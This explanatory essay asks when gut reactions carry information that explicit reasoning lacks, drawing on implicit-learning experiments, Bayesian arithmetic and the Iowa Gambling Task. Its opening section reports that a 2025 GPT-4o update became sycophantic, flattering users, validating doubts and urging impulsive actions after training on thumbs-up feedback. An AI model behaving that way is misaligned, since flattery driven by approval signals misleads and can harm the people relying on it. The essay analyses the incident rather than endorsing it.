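# When gut reactions carry information that explicit reasoning lacks

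## What does it mean for a gut reaction to carry information?

A gut reaction is a fast evaluative response, felt or bodily, that arrives without stated reasons. For example, a buyer dislikes a house on reaching the doorstep, or a nurse worries about a patient whose chart looks normal. Explicit reasoning is judgement from considerations that the person, or a formal model, can state. Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient. But gut reactions may offer more than efficiency. The nurse's worry may depend on a real feature of the patient that the chart leaves out, though it may also depend on how badly the nurse slept. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have tried to work out when gut reactions depend on relevant features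 and when they depend on something irrelevant. The problem now matters to companies that train AI systems on people's quick reactions.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), part of the cause lay in training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of rewards scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had together weakened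 the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, reported that users preferred the answers of one candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI also ran what it calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it comes across. Some of these testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the user data. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed.

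The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers stated the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of the vibe check had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overruled a stated reason as well as a hunch.

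A thumbs-up is itself a quick reaction, so OpenAI was weighing the gut reactions of many users, pooled into numbers, against those of a few specialists. The specialists turned out to be right this time, but that alone is little evidence of how far to trust them next time, because the post-mortem doesn't report how many earlier updates felt off to somebody and turned out fine.

### Cues, signal, noise and bias

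A cue is an observable feature of a situation that is statistically related to an outcome. For instance, extravagant praise in a chatbot's replies is a cue that the chatbot will mislead people who rely on it. Signal is what a reaction adds to the explicit information when predicting something the person cares about. Noise is unsystematic variation in reactions or choices, bias is their systematic deviation from a stated standard, and error is noise and bias combined.

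Radiologists' judgments can contain both noise and bias. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) cites evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. It adds that a radiologist who has just seen several negative X-rays in a row may feel that a positive one is due. Tiredness adds noise if it scatters the readings in both directions, while the expectation adds bias if it pushes them the same way each time.

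Whether variation in judgments looks systematic or random can depend on what an observer has on record. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) mention a finding that judges in Louisiana give longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. An observer with a record of those losses can see a systematic pattern in the extra months, which would otherwise look random. Alur and colleagues class them as noise because the football has no bearing on the case. *Man and machine* (2026), on AI and judicial decisions, similarly separates the recorded and unrecorded information behind a judge's prediction from irrelevant noise.

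A gut reaction can be biased and still carry information. Suppose a doctor overestimates every patient's risk by ten percentage points. If the estimates also rise and fall with something real that the chart omits, a colleague who knows about the bias can subtract the ten points and use the corrected estimate.

### The test in symbols

A gut reaction G carries information about an outcome Y beyond the explicit information X if Y and G remain dependent given X, meaning that P(Y | X, G) ≠ P(Y | X) for at least some values of X and G that actually occur. For example, among cases that look alike on paper, a person's unease carries information if trouble is more or less common when they felt uneasy than when they did not.

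Alur and colleagues built a statistical test on this condition, using an expert's prediction in place of G. They suppose that the outcome depends on X, on private information U that is not in the record, and on chance. The expert's prediction may depend on X, U and the expert's own idiosyncrasies. Given X, the prediction can add information about the outcome only if U affects both. A bad mood fails this condition because it changes the prediction but has no connection with the outcome. A real danger that the expert cannot perceive also fails it, because the danger affects the outcome but not the prediction.

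An expert's guess can carry information that an algorithm lacks even when the algorithm is more accurate, as their toy example shows. The outcome is X plus U plus chance. An algorithm uses the exact value of X but has no access to U. An expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative. When X varies widely, the expert loses most of the information in X, and the algorithm predicts much better. Yet the expert's guess still contains information about the sign of U, which no algorithm restricted to X can recover. Another expert who registered only the sign of X could be just as inaccurate and would add nothing to the algorithm's prediction.

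### How much a reaction adds

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the amount by which a gut reaction should change an estimate. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of a company's updates cause serious trouble, and that a tester feels uneasy about 60% of the troublesome updates and 20% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so the tester's unease triples the odds of trouble from 2 to 98 to 6 to 98. This raises the probability from 2% to 6/104, or about 5.8%.

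Out of 1,000 updates, 20 cause trouble, and the tester feels uneasy about 12 of them. The tester also feels uneasy about 196 of the 980 harmless updates. So 196 of the 208 alarms are false, about 94%. Still, an update that makes the tester uneasy is almost three times as likely to cause trouble as the average update.

Whether that information is useful depends on the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected loss if used optimally. In the example, a calm tester lowers the chance of trouble from 2% to about 1%. If a thorough investigation would always prevent the damage, consulting the tester improves the decision when the investigation costs between about 1% and 5.8% of that damage. An investigation that costs less is worth running however the tester feels, and one that costs more is not worth running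 at all.

The contribution disappears if X already contains the cue behind the reaction. Suppose that the tester's unease has a single source, extravagant praise in the model's replies, which occurs in 75% of troublesome updates and 25% of harmless ones. The tester feels uneasy about 80% of the updates that contain such praise and none of the others, which reproduces the 60% and 20% above. The company then starts to detect the praise automatically and adds the result to X. In 10,000 updates, 2,600 contain the praise, and 150 of these (5.8%) cause trouble. The rate is the same for the 2,080 that make the tester uneasy, of which 120 cause trouble, and the 520 that don't, of which 30 do, so the tester's feeling adds no information once the company knows about the praise.

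A hunch therefore carries information relative to a particular record, and a better record can already contain what the hunch would add. After the rollback, OpenAI began to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gave OpenAI's own figures from targeted tests, which showed that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with its successor, GPT-5. With measurements like these, a tester's feeling that a model flatters too much should add less than it did in April 2025, though a feeling about a fault that nobody yet measures could add as much as before.

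### Tracking a fact and expressing a value

The outcomes discussed so far have been matters of fact, but a gut reaction can also express something the person values, whether or not it tracks anything. The testers' unease about GPT-4o plausibly did both, since it responded to a real fault and reflected their wish for an honest model. When a woman recoils from a feverish friend she has come to nurse, her reaction tracks an infection, but she doesn't want to keep away from him. A man's reluctance to part with his grandmother's wobbly table expresses something he values a good deal, even though it predicts nothing about the table.

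Other reactions do neither. Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, Feed systematically ranked Black friends' posts lower for white users and white friends' posts lower for Black users. In India, the same happened between Hindus and Muslims. The gap remained after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the content, yet when asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Kleinberg et al. attribute the gap to automatic behaviour. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and in a laboratory version time pressure seemed to make the bias worse. On this reading, the algorithm had learned from quick clicks that tracked nothing about the posts and expressed no preference the users would acknowledge.

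Users' approval of GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because a thumbs-up could come from someone who loved the model or from someone it harmed. Approval was a poor guide to the quality of advice. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which suggests that people clicked on what pleased them at the moment. But some users went on preferring the model. OpenAI (2026), announcing its retirement from ChatGPT that February, said it had already brought the model back once after paying customers asked for it. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, chief executive Sam Altman said that some users "really love" the model and that it had caused some users harm they did not want.

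### Where the information comes from

Information can enter a reaction by three routes, none of which requires the person to know the reason: evolution, personal experience and culture.

The ability to detect illness in other people probably evolved. Arshamian, Sundelin and colleagues (2021), in *Human sickness detection is not dependent on cultural experience*, injected 13 Swedish volunteers with a bacterial toxin that provokes an immune response and, on another occasion, with harmless saline. They photographed the volunteers about two hours after each injection, before temperature and heart rate had peaked. People in six communities then judged the faces. Three of the communities were traditionally hunter-gatherer, with little experience of strangers. All six groups told sick faces from healthy ones better than chance, and the Swedes were not systematically better than everyone else, so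 familiarity with Swedish faces cannot explain the result. The participants had presumably seen illness among their own neighbours, though, so the study does not prove that the ability is inborn.

They were also answering a direct question, which is different from having a gut reaction. Reactions to smell are closer to one. In *Human scent as a first-line defense against disease*, people given the toxin smelled more unpleasant within hours than people given a placebo. The evidence from natural infections is weaker. *Humans can detect axillary odor cues of an acute respiratory infection* describes an earlier experiment by the same group in which raters tended to find samples from sick donors more disgusting, but the difference was not statistically significant.

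The gut reactions of OpenAI's testers, for example, drew on personal experience. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who had absorbed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They could compare a new model with the Spec without going through it line by line. Kleinberg et al. note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when the environment is fairly predictable and people have practiced in it repeatedly.

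Culture can pass on an aversion with a mistaken explanation, or with none. Sikuani women in Colombia avoid many fish during pregnancy, especially large, carnivorous and sharp-toothed ones, because they associate these fish with disease sent by the protector spirits of aquatic animals. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* points out that carnivorous fish accumulate more pesticides and heavy metals, so avoiding them may protect the women for a reason unrelated to spirits. The evidence is firmer in Fiji, where taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women target the most toxic marine species, according to research summarised in *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* reports that these taboos reduce the risk of fish poisoning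 during pregnancy by 30%. It also cites evidence that taboos elsewhere, on foods such as eggs, milk and fruit, contribute to undernutrition in mothers and babies. A woman may feel the same reluctance to eat a forbidden food whether the taboo she grew up with is protective or harmful.

### Why preference inference needs the distinction

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from choices, ratings or other behaviour. Kleinberg et al. imagine a smart pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders accordingly. The owner cannot resist Doritos and used to keep only small bags in the house, but the pantry orders larger and larger ones. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, yet the owner ends up eating more Doritos than he or she wants to. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point with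 a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The lapses are systematic, so treating them as random errors does not help. A model could predict every one of them and still miss what the smoker values. How a system should respond depends on the kind of reaction it has observed. If the reaction tracks a hidden fact, as the testers' unease did, the system should look for the fact. The man's attachment to the table fails every test of prediction, but it is itself the preference, so the system should neither search for a fact behind it nor discard it as noise. The clicks that shaped Facebook's Feed deserve less weight than either. All of these can reach the system as the same kind of data, a choice or a rating, and behaviour alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

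## Can people learn patterns that they cannot put into words?

Experience can shape people's reactions without enabling them to explain those reactions. Native speakers notice at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, but few could state the rule it breaks. Psychologists call it implicit learning when someone learns a pattern without being able to report it. If implicit learning is common, the reasons people give will often leave out things they have learned. Many researchers came to believe it is common because of two laboratory tasks, from 1967 and 1984, but critics have disputed the evidence ever since.

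### Reber's letter strings

The psychologist Arthur Reber, who coined the term "implicit learning", used an artificial grammar in his 1967 experiment. The grammar is a diagram of points joined by one-way arrows, each labeled with a letter. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down each letter along the way produces a grammatical string, such as MVT, MTTV or VXVRXR.

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes an experiment in which participants memorised a set of grammatical strings without knowing that the strings followed rules. They then learned that there were rules and judged which of 44 new strings obeyed them. They got 79% right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, though they could not report the rules.

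Some people do well on this task even when they have no confidence in their answers. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which participants classified 65% of strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing. That figure comes from only ten people, whose scores varied widely.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied how people control a system rather than classify items. In their best-known task, participants manage a simulated sugar factory and try to hold output at 9,000 tons. On each turn, they choose how many workers to employ and then see how much sugar the factory produces. Output within 1,000 tons of the target usually counts as a success.

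Output depends on the current workforce and on the previous output. With workers W counted in hundreds and sugar P in thousands of tons, the hidden equation is

P(now) = 2 × W(now) − P(before),

plus a random component that often moves the result up or down by one unit. Suppose that the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the manager employs 700 workers. Leaving the random component aside, the next output is 14 − 6 = 8, or 8,000 tons. If the manager keeps the same 700 workers, output falls back to 14 − 8 = 6, or 6,000 tons. The factory swings up and down while the manager changes nothing, which makes the rule hard to spot. Even a manager who knew the equation would hit the target on only about 83% of turns in the long run, because of the random component.

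People running the simulated factory do better than chance but fall far short of the best possible play, according to *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model*. Even successful managers often cannot describe how the factory works, and telling them generally doesn't help them run it. Berry and Broadbent found the same pattern in a companion task, in which people tried to keep a computer "person" friendly. Participants hit the target more often in their second 30 turns than in their first 30, but their answers to a questionnaire about the task did not improve. Explaining the rule to participants improved their answers but not their performance.

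The people who manage the factory best sometimes give the worst answers to questions about it. In *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offered a simpler explanation for this than one part of the mind learning to run the factory while another learns to talk about it. Good managers keep the factory near its target, so they see only a few of the situations it can get into, while bad managers see many more and can answer more questions about them afterwards.

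### Were the researchers asking the right question?

Shanks and St. John set two conditions for concluding that learning was unconscious. Under the information criterion, the test of awareness must measure knowledge of the information that actually produced the performance. Under the sensitivity criterion, the awareness test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does.

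An experiment from the 1950s shows how a study can fail the information criterion. Researchers asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to produce more plural nouns, apparently without knowing why. Dulany (1961) found that participants thought the experimenter approved when they kept naming the same kind of thing. Someone who had won approval for "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which was also a plural noun. The experimenters had asked about a different rule from the one participants were following, and Shanks and St. John conclude that the participants knew what they were doing.

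Something similar probably happened with Reber's strings. A person can classify many of them correctly by remembering which letters tend to occur together, without knowing the grammar. When Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) asked participants which letter pairs they had seen in training, only 3 of 25 old pairs seemed less familiar than any of the new ones. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson (1990) trained people on strings broken into chunks. Participants then wrongly accepted 50% of the ungrammatical strings that put familiar chunks in a forbidden order, but only 26% of those in which the chunks themselves were wrong. On this evidence, people mostly learn fragments, which they can recognise, and Reber's participants could not report the rules because they had not learned any.

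Knowledge of fragments, such as letter pairs, doesn't explain every result. Altmann and colleagues showed people letter strings and then tested them on sequences of musical tones generated by the same grammar. Seeing the letters improved people's classification of the tones by about five percentage points, even though the tones contained no letter pairs to recognize. Shanks and St. John reply that people may have noticed something simple that they could report, such as that the first two symbols always differ.

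The sensitivity criterion raises a harder problem, because participants who have to recall the rules get no reminders, whereas those classifying a string can see it on the screen. Dienes and colleagues (1991) therefore showed people the beginning of a string and asked which letters could come next. This test brought out more knowledge than free description did, and it was more sensitive than the classification task. But Reber and his colleagues had already objected that people might pass such tests using unconscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John reply that an unhurried judgement about the next letter looks like a typical conscious one, though they admit that this is an assumption. They add that without such tests, researchers would have only verbal reports and could never tell unconscious knowledge from conscious knowledge that participants had not reported.

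Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, extended the criticism to research on choice. They argued that a test of awareness should be reliable, sensitive, relevant to the behaviour, and as close in time to the behaviour as possible. They found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the research they reviewed. This included studies of the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game often cited as proof that people's bodies react to the difference between good and bad choices before they are consciously aware of it.

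In one famous experiment that Newell and Shanks criticize, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. Shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, gave its quality as their reason, and denied that position had affected them. Newell and Shanks suggest that shoppers looked along the row from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. A shopper who did this would choose the rightmost pair and would be telling the truth about judging quality.

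That may well mean the shoppers knew why they chose as they did, although nobody had asked them whether they compared the stockings in this way. It is less useful to anyone trying to learn their preferences. "Better quality" is a sincere answer, but it leaves out the order of viewing, and the shopper would probably have chosen a different pair if the same one had been on the left.

### The trouble with picking out "unaware" people afterwards

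In most experiments some participants notice the pattern and some don't, so researchers have often tested everyone's awareness at the end, excluded those who seemed aware, and checked whether the rest still learned. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argues that this method can produce apparent evidence of unconscious learning even when none occurred.

Suppose 200 people practise a task with a hidden pattern. Half of them consciously notice it, which makes them 80 milliseconds faster. The other half notice nothing and gain nothing, so nobody learns unconsciously. The researcher then gives an awareness test that classifies people correctly 70% of the time. The test labels 100 people "unaware", of whom 70 noticed nothing and 30 noticed the pattern. This group's average gain is (30 × 80 + 70 × 0) / 100 = 24 milliseconds. The researcher reports that unaware people learned, but the whole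 gain came from the 30 aware people the test misclassified.

With a perfect test the group's gain would be zero. With a test no better than a coin toss it would be 40 milliseconds, the average for all 200 people. This is regression to the mean: people selected for an extreme score on one imperfect measure tend to lie closer to the average on another. Shanks gives the general formula

z(X) = r × z(Y),

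where z(Y) is how far a person's awareness score lies from the average, in standard deviations, r is the correlation between awareness and performance, and z(X) is the performance score to expect. If r is 0.28, people who score 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness should be only about 0.36 below average on performance.

Shanks also simulated 200 people who, by design, had no unconscious knowledge. Their performance and awareness scores both came from a single store of knowledge, with random error added to each. Those who scored zero or less on awareness still averaged 64 on performance, compared with 101 for the whole group.

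The same arithmetic fits a much-cited experiment on blinking. Clark and Squire paired a sound with a puff of air to the eye and found that people who seemed unaware of the pairing still learned to blink at the sound, but only when the sound and the puff overlapped. With overlap, the correlation between awareness and blinking was close to zero, so the formula predicts that people classed as unaware will blink about as much as everyone else. When a gap separated the sound and the puff, the correlation was about 0.7 and the unaware group did not learn. Shanks concedes that regression cannot explain why the two correlations differed so much.

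Small samples can also make awareness hard to detect. Shanks describes a pooled analysis of 67 experiments on contextual cueing, in which people find a target faster in displays that they have seen before. None of the 67 had found significant awareness of the repetition, but the pooled results showed a small but clear amount. Each awareness test had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. So at least some participants knew something about the repeated displays, though this doesn't prove that all of the learning depended on awareness.

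Regression to the mean does not rule out unconscious learning either. Shanks ran another simulation in which half the people learned without awareness, and selecting the low scorers produced the same kind of result. The method cannot show whether people learned unconsciously, so decades of findings that relied on it are weaker evidence than they seemed.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

The clearest recent evidence against unconscious learning comes from the Hebb task, which Donald Hebb introduced in 1961. People see a series of lists and recall each one immediately. One list repeats among the others, and people gradually get better at recalling it. For decades, most researchers believed that people improved whether or not they noticed the repetition.

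In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) reanalysed the three studies behind that belief. The original analyses allowed initial performance to differ between the repeated list and the other lists, even though the repeated list is as new as the others when it first appears. When Musfeld and Oberauer set the same starting level for all the lists, they found strong evidence for an effect of awareness in every experiment.

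They also analysed two larger data sets of about 300 people each, one using arrays of coloured squares and the other lists of nine consonants. Among people who said at the end that they had noticed no repetition, the data from the squares gave evidence against any learning, while the data from the consonants gave evidence for a very small amount. Musfeld and Oberauer think this small effect may come from people who misjudged their own awareness. The smooth group average was misleading, because individuals typically showed no improvement for a while and then learned the list quickly, each starting at a different point.

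Participants in both data sets had also said after every trial whether they had seen the list before. Among those who both noticed the repetition and learned the list, awareness came before the improvement or at the same time in every case. Asking after every trial gives stronger evidence than a questionnaire at the end, but it may have prompted people to look for repetitions. Shanks and St. John describe a conditioning study in which such questions during learning raised the share of relationships that people could later identify from 18% to 77%.

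Quick sequences of movements have given a different result. In *Underlying Sources of Response-Response Contingency Learning*, Rothermund, Martini and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to press one of three keys according to where a dot appeared. Over 900 trials, the dot moved from each position to one of the other two 80% of the time and to the third 20% of the time. People responded 65 milliseconds faster when the dot made the more likely move. About half of that advantage came from repeating the response that had followed the same key press last time, which the researchers do not count as learning a regularity. After accounting for this repetition, people were still 32 milliseconds faster.

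At the end, participants judged whether each of the six possible moves had been common or rare, and got 62.9% right. The remaining advantage was 40 milliseconds for moves they judged correctly and 19 milliseconds for those they got wrong. Rothermund and colleagues conclude that part of the learning happens outside awareness, but they acknowledge their awareness test may have been unreliable.

The test of conscious knowledge would not have to be very unreliable to produce these figures. Suppose people consciously knew 46% of the moves, were 70 milliseconds faster on those, and learned nothing about the others. Suppose they also judged the known moves correctly 78% of the time and guessed at the rest. They would get about 63% right overall, and their average advantage would be about 40 milliseconds on moves they judged correctly and 19 on moves they judged wrongly. The results are compatible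 with unconscious learning but can also be explained without it.

Other attempts to detect implicit learning from response speed have found little learning of any kind. Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, ran three experiments with 28, 38 and 32 people, who clicked on words, pictures or shapes as quickly as they could. An earlier item in each sequence predicted the last one, so anyone who had learned the pattern should have slowed down when it changed. None of the groups as a whole showed convincing signs of learning it. But 3 people in the first experiment and 7 in the second did respond as if they had learned it, and the same people did very well when later asked to complete or judge sequences. Jenkins and colleagues suspect that the clicking task prevented learning by making people attend to each item separately.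 If so, the results provide little evidence about whether learning can be unconscious.

In *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments to test whether people would remember grammatical sequences of shapes better than ungrammatical ones, and found no clear benefit. But when the same people had to say which sequences followed the pattern, they were right 59% and then 65% of the time in the laboratory, and 55% and then 58% online. Contrary to the usual expectation, the direct question detected knowledge that the indirect measure had missed. By the time they were asked, participants had seen more examples and knew there was a pattern to find, so some of the learning may have come late.

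These results support the critics' view for tasks in which people memorise lists, but they don't settle the question for fast movements. They also suggest that Reber's 79% was unusually high.

### Knowing more than one says

Most of this dispute concerns what people are aware of while they learn. Someone deciding how much to trust a hunch needs only the weaker claim that people know things that don't appear in the reasons they ordinarily give. Shanks and St. John accept this claim, writing that numerous satisfactory demonstrations have shown people learning something and then describing it poorly. They add that this matters for applied psychology, even though it is weak evidence of unconscious learning.

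Mathews and colleagues (1989) measured how much people's stated reasons leave out. They interrupted people who were learning an artificial grammar and asked them to instruct an imaginary partner in how to recognise strings that fit the grammar. Other people then tried to classify strings using those instructions, and did worse than the people who had written them. The gap reflects knowledge that the writers could use but did not pass on. Readers of the instructions lacked that knowledge whether it was unconscious or merely hard to recall on request.

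Follow-up questions can sometimes draw out a cue that a person didn't mention at first. A nurse who worries about a patient with a normal chart might say only that the patient "doesn't look right". If a colleague asks how the patient's breathing or colour compares with yesterday's, the nurse might identify the change at once, and the cue could then go into the chart. Questions about particular cases and features may work better than asking for a general rule, since people in the letter-string experiments recognised letter pairs and continuations far more readily than they described rules. A nurse who can't answer even those questions may still be responding to something real, but colleagues then have no stated cue to check.

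The same experiments suggest when such a feeling is likely to be mistaken. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson's participants accepted half of the strings that put familiar chunks in a forbidden order, because the chunks looked right. A person who judges a situation by its familiar pieces can judge ordinary cases well and still misjudge a new case made from the same pieces.

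## Do bodily signals steer choices before people know why?

Someone who cannot say what worries them may still notice a tight stomach or sweaty palms. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that such signals are a normal part of deciding, and that they can push people towards a good choice before they understand why it is good. If he is right, measuring the body might reveal something a person has learned but cannot yet report. Most of the evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task.

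### Damasio's hypothesis

The idea came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) described people who had been intelligent and successful before the damage. Afterwards they chose unsuitable friends and activities, and lost money and social standing. Their IQ, memory, language and logic stayed normal, but they felt and expressed little emotion in situations that would usually provoke it. Damasio suspected that this lack of emotion explained their bad decisions.

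Suppose a man lends money to a charming acquaintance, never gets it back, and feels sick about it. On Damasio's account, the man's ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the link brings back some of that bodily state, which marks lending as a bad option. Damasio called this signal a somatic marker. The man may feel it as an alarm, or it may bias him without his noticing. He can still reason about the loan, but the marker lets him drop some options quickly, so he has fewer to think through.

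Damasio added that the body need not change at all, because the brain can produce the pattern of activity that a bodily change would have caused. He thought this "as if" route might be the more common one. It makes the hypothesis harder to test, because dry palms are only weak evidence against it, even though sweating palms support it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, rejects the idea that the body plays an important role and treats the hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory of emotion.

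### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed the game to reproduce the patients' difficulties in a laboratory. A player receives $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know that.

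| Deck | Win per card | Penalties per ten cards | Total penalty per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from a bad deck pay $100 each, or $1,000, but carry $1,250 in penalties, an average loss of $25 a card. Ten cards from a good deck pay $50 each, or $500, and carry $250 in penalties, an average gain of $25 a card. A player who took all 100 cards from the bad decks would expect to lose $2,500, more than the original stake. The bad decks are tempting because their wins are steady and their penalties unpredictable.

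### The 1997 experiment

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues recorded players' skin conductance during the game. Emotional arousal makes people sweat, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. The researchers were most interested in the five seconds before each choice, because a somatic marker should appear while the player is considering a deck. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it.

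*The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), describes a study in which ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage played a card game. The healthy players went through four stages. Before the first penalty, they had no basis for judging the decks. From about card 10, in what the researchers called the pre-hunch stage, they had met penalties but had no idea what was happening. By about card 50, they had a hunch that some decks were riskier. By about card 80, in the conceptual stage, most could explain which decks were bad and why.

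Bechara and his colleagues reported that healthy players began to favour the good decks in the pre-hunch stage, when they also began to show stronger skin responses before choosing from the bad decks. About three in ten healthy players never reached the conceptual stage but still played normally. Half of the patients reached it but kept choosing badly. None of the patients developed skin responses before a risky choice. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does.

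The claim about the pre-hunch stage made the experiment famous, but it rested on only two statistically nonsignificant trends in ten people. *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) pointed out that the early preference for good decks was not significant. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) reported that the difference in skin responses between good and bad decks was not significant at any stage.

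### What players could say when asked directly

Maia and McClelland suspected that the players had known more than the open questions brought out, a problem familiar from research on implicit learning. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck and to name the one they would keep if they could choose from only one. It also asked what each deck paid on average, and for three figures from which Maia and McClelland could work out the average themselves:

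calculated net = win per card − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty.

A player who understood deck B perfectly would report figures that imply an average loss of $25 a card: 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250 = −25.

Maia and McClelland counted a choice or an answer as correct if it favoured one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. They did not count decks C and D as correct from the start, because one of the $100 decks has nine winning cards before its first penalty, and a player may be $900 ahead on it with no reason to suspect it.

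From card 20 onwards, most players gave correct answers on every measure. That alone shows little, since a player who guessed would be right half the time. The stronger result is that virtually all the players who were choosing well gave their highest rating to one of the best decks, and the great majority also gave figures that justified the rating. One apparent exception seems to have been playing at random. Another gave figures that favored the wrong deck, but her written comments included a reason that could have guided her choices.

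Much of the apparent gap between feeling and reason in the 1997 experiment came from the way the researchers questioned players. During the hunch stage, which lasted about 30 cards, players favoured some decks but could not say why, which looks like a pure gut reaction. When players were asked the detailed questions, however, those who had a preference could nearly always give reasons for it. *Emotion-based learning*, a review of work on the game, similarly notes that the Iowa group looked for a general, formal understanding when they assessed awareness. A player could lack that understanding and still know that deck B occasionally produces a very large loss.

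Maia and McClelland acknowledged that being able to state a reason for a choice does not prove that the reason produced it. Answering the questionnaire may also have given players some of the knowledge it measured. *Performance Under Stress*, an eye-tracking study of the game, warns that regularly asking players to assess the decks could encourage them to reason. But players who answered the detailed questions did not choose significantly better than those who answered the open ones. Fernie and Tunney describe another experiment, by Persaud and colleagues, in which players bet on each choice. Detailed questions led players to bet sensibly earlier in the game, but not to start choosing the good decks any sooner. If awareness had been driving their choices, we would expect those to improve earlier too.

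### Patients who know and still choose badly

The Iowa group (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland had tested the wrong thing. They accepted that players know more than the 1997 questions revealed, but argued that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, whatever the person knows about the facts. Their best evidence was the patients who could identify the bad decks but kept choosing them. They asked why, if knowledge causes the skin responses, these patients did not sweat before choices they knew were bad.

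Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might cut the connections from conscious knowledge to action and to the sweat glands. If so, conscious knowledge could drive both choices and sweating in a healthy brain. Data from the patients cannot easily distinguish this explanation from Damasio's, because both predict a patient who knows which choices are better but does not sweat and chooses badly.

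The group also weakened their claim in the 2005 reply. In 1997 they had written that unconscious biases come before conscious knowledge, but in the reply they wrote that this was not the central feature of the hypothesis. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, still presents the stronger version, in which emotion comes first and contributes to explicit knowledge. If the hypothesis is only that emotion assists decisions, it is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to expect the body to reveal anything the person could not report.

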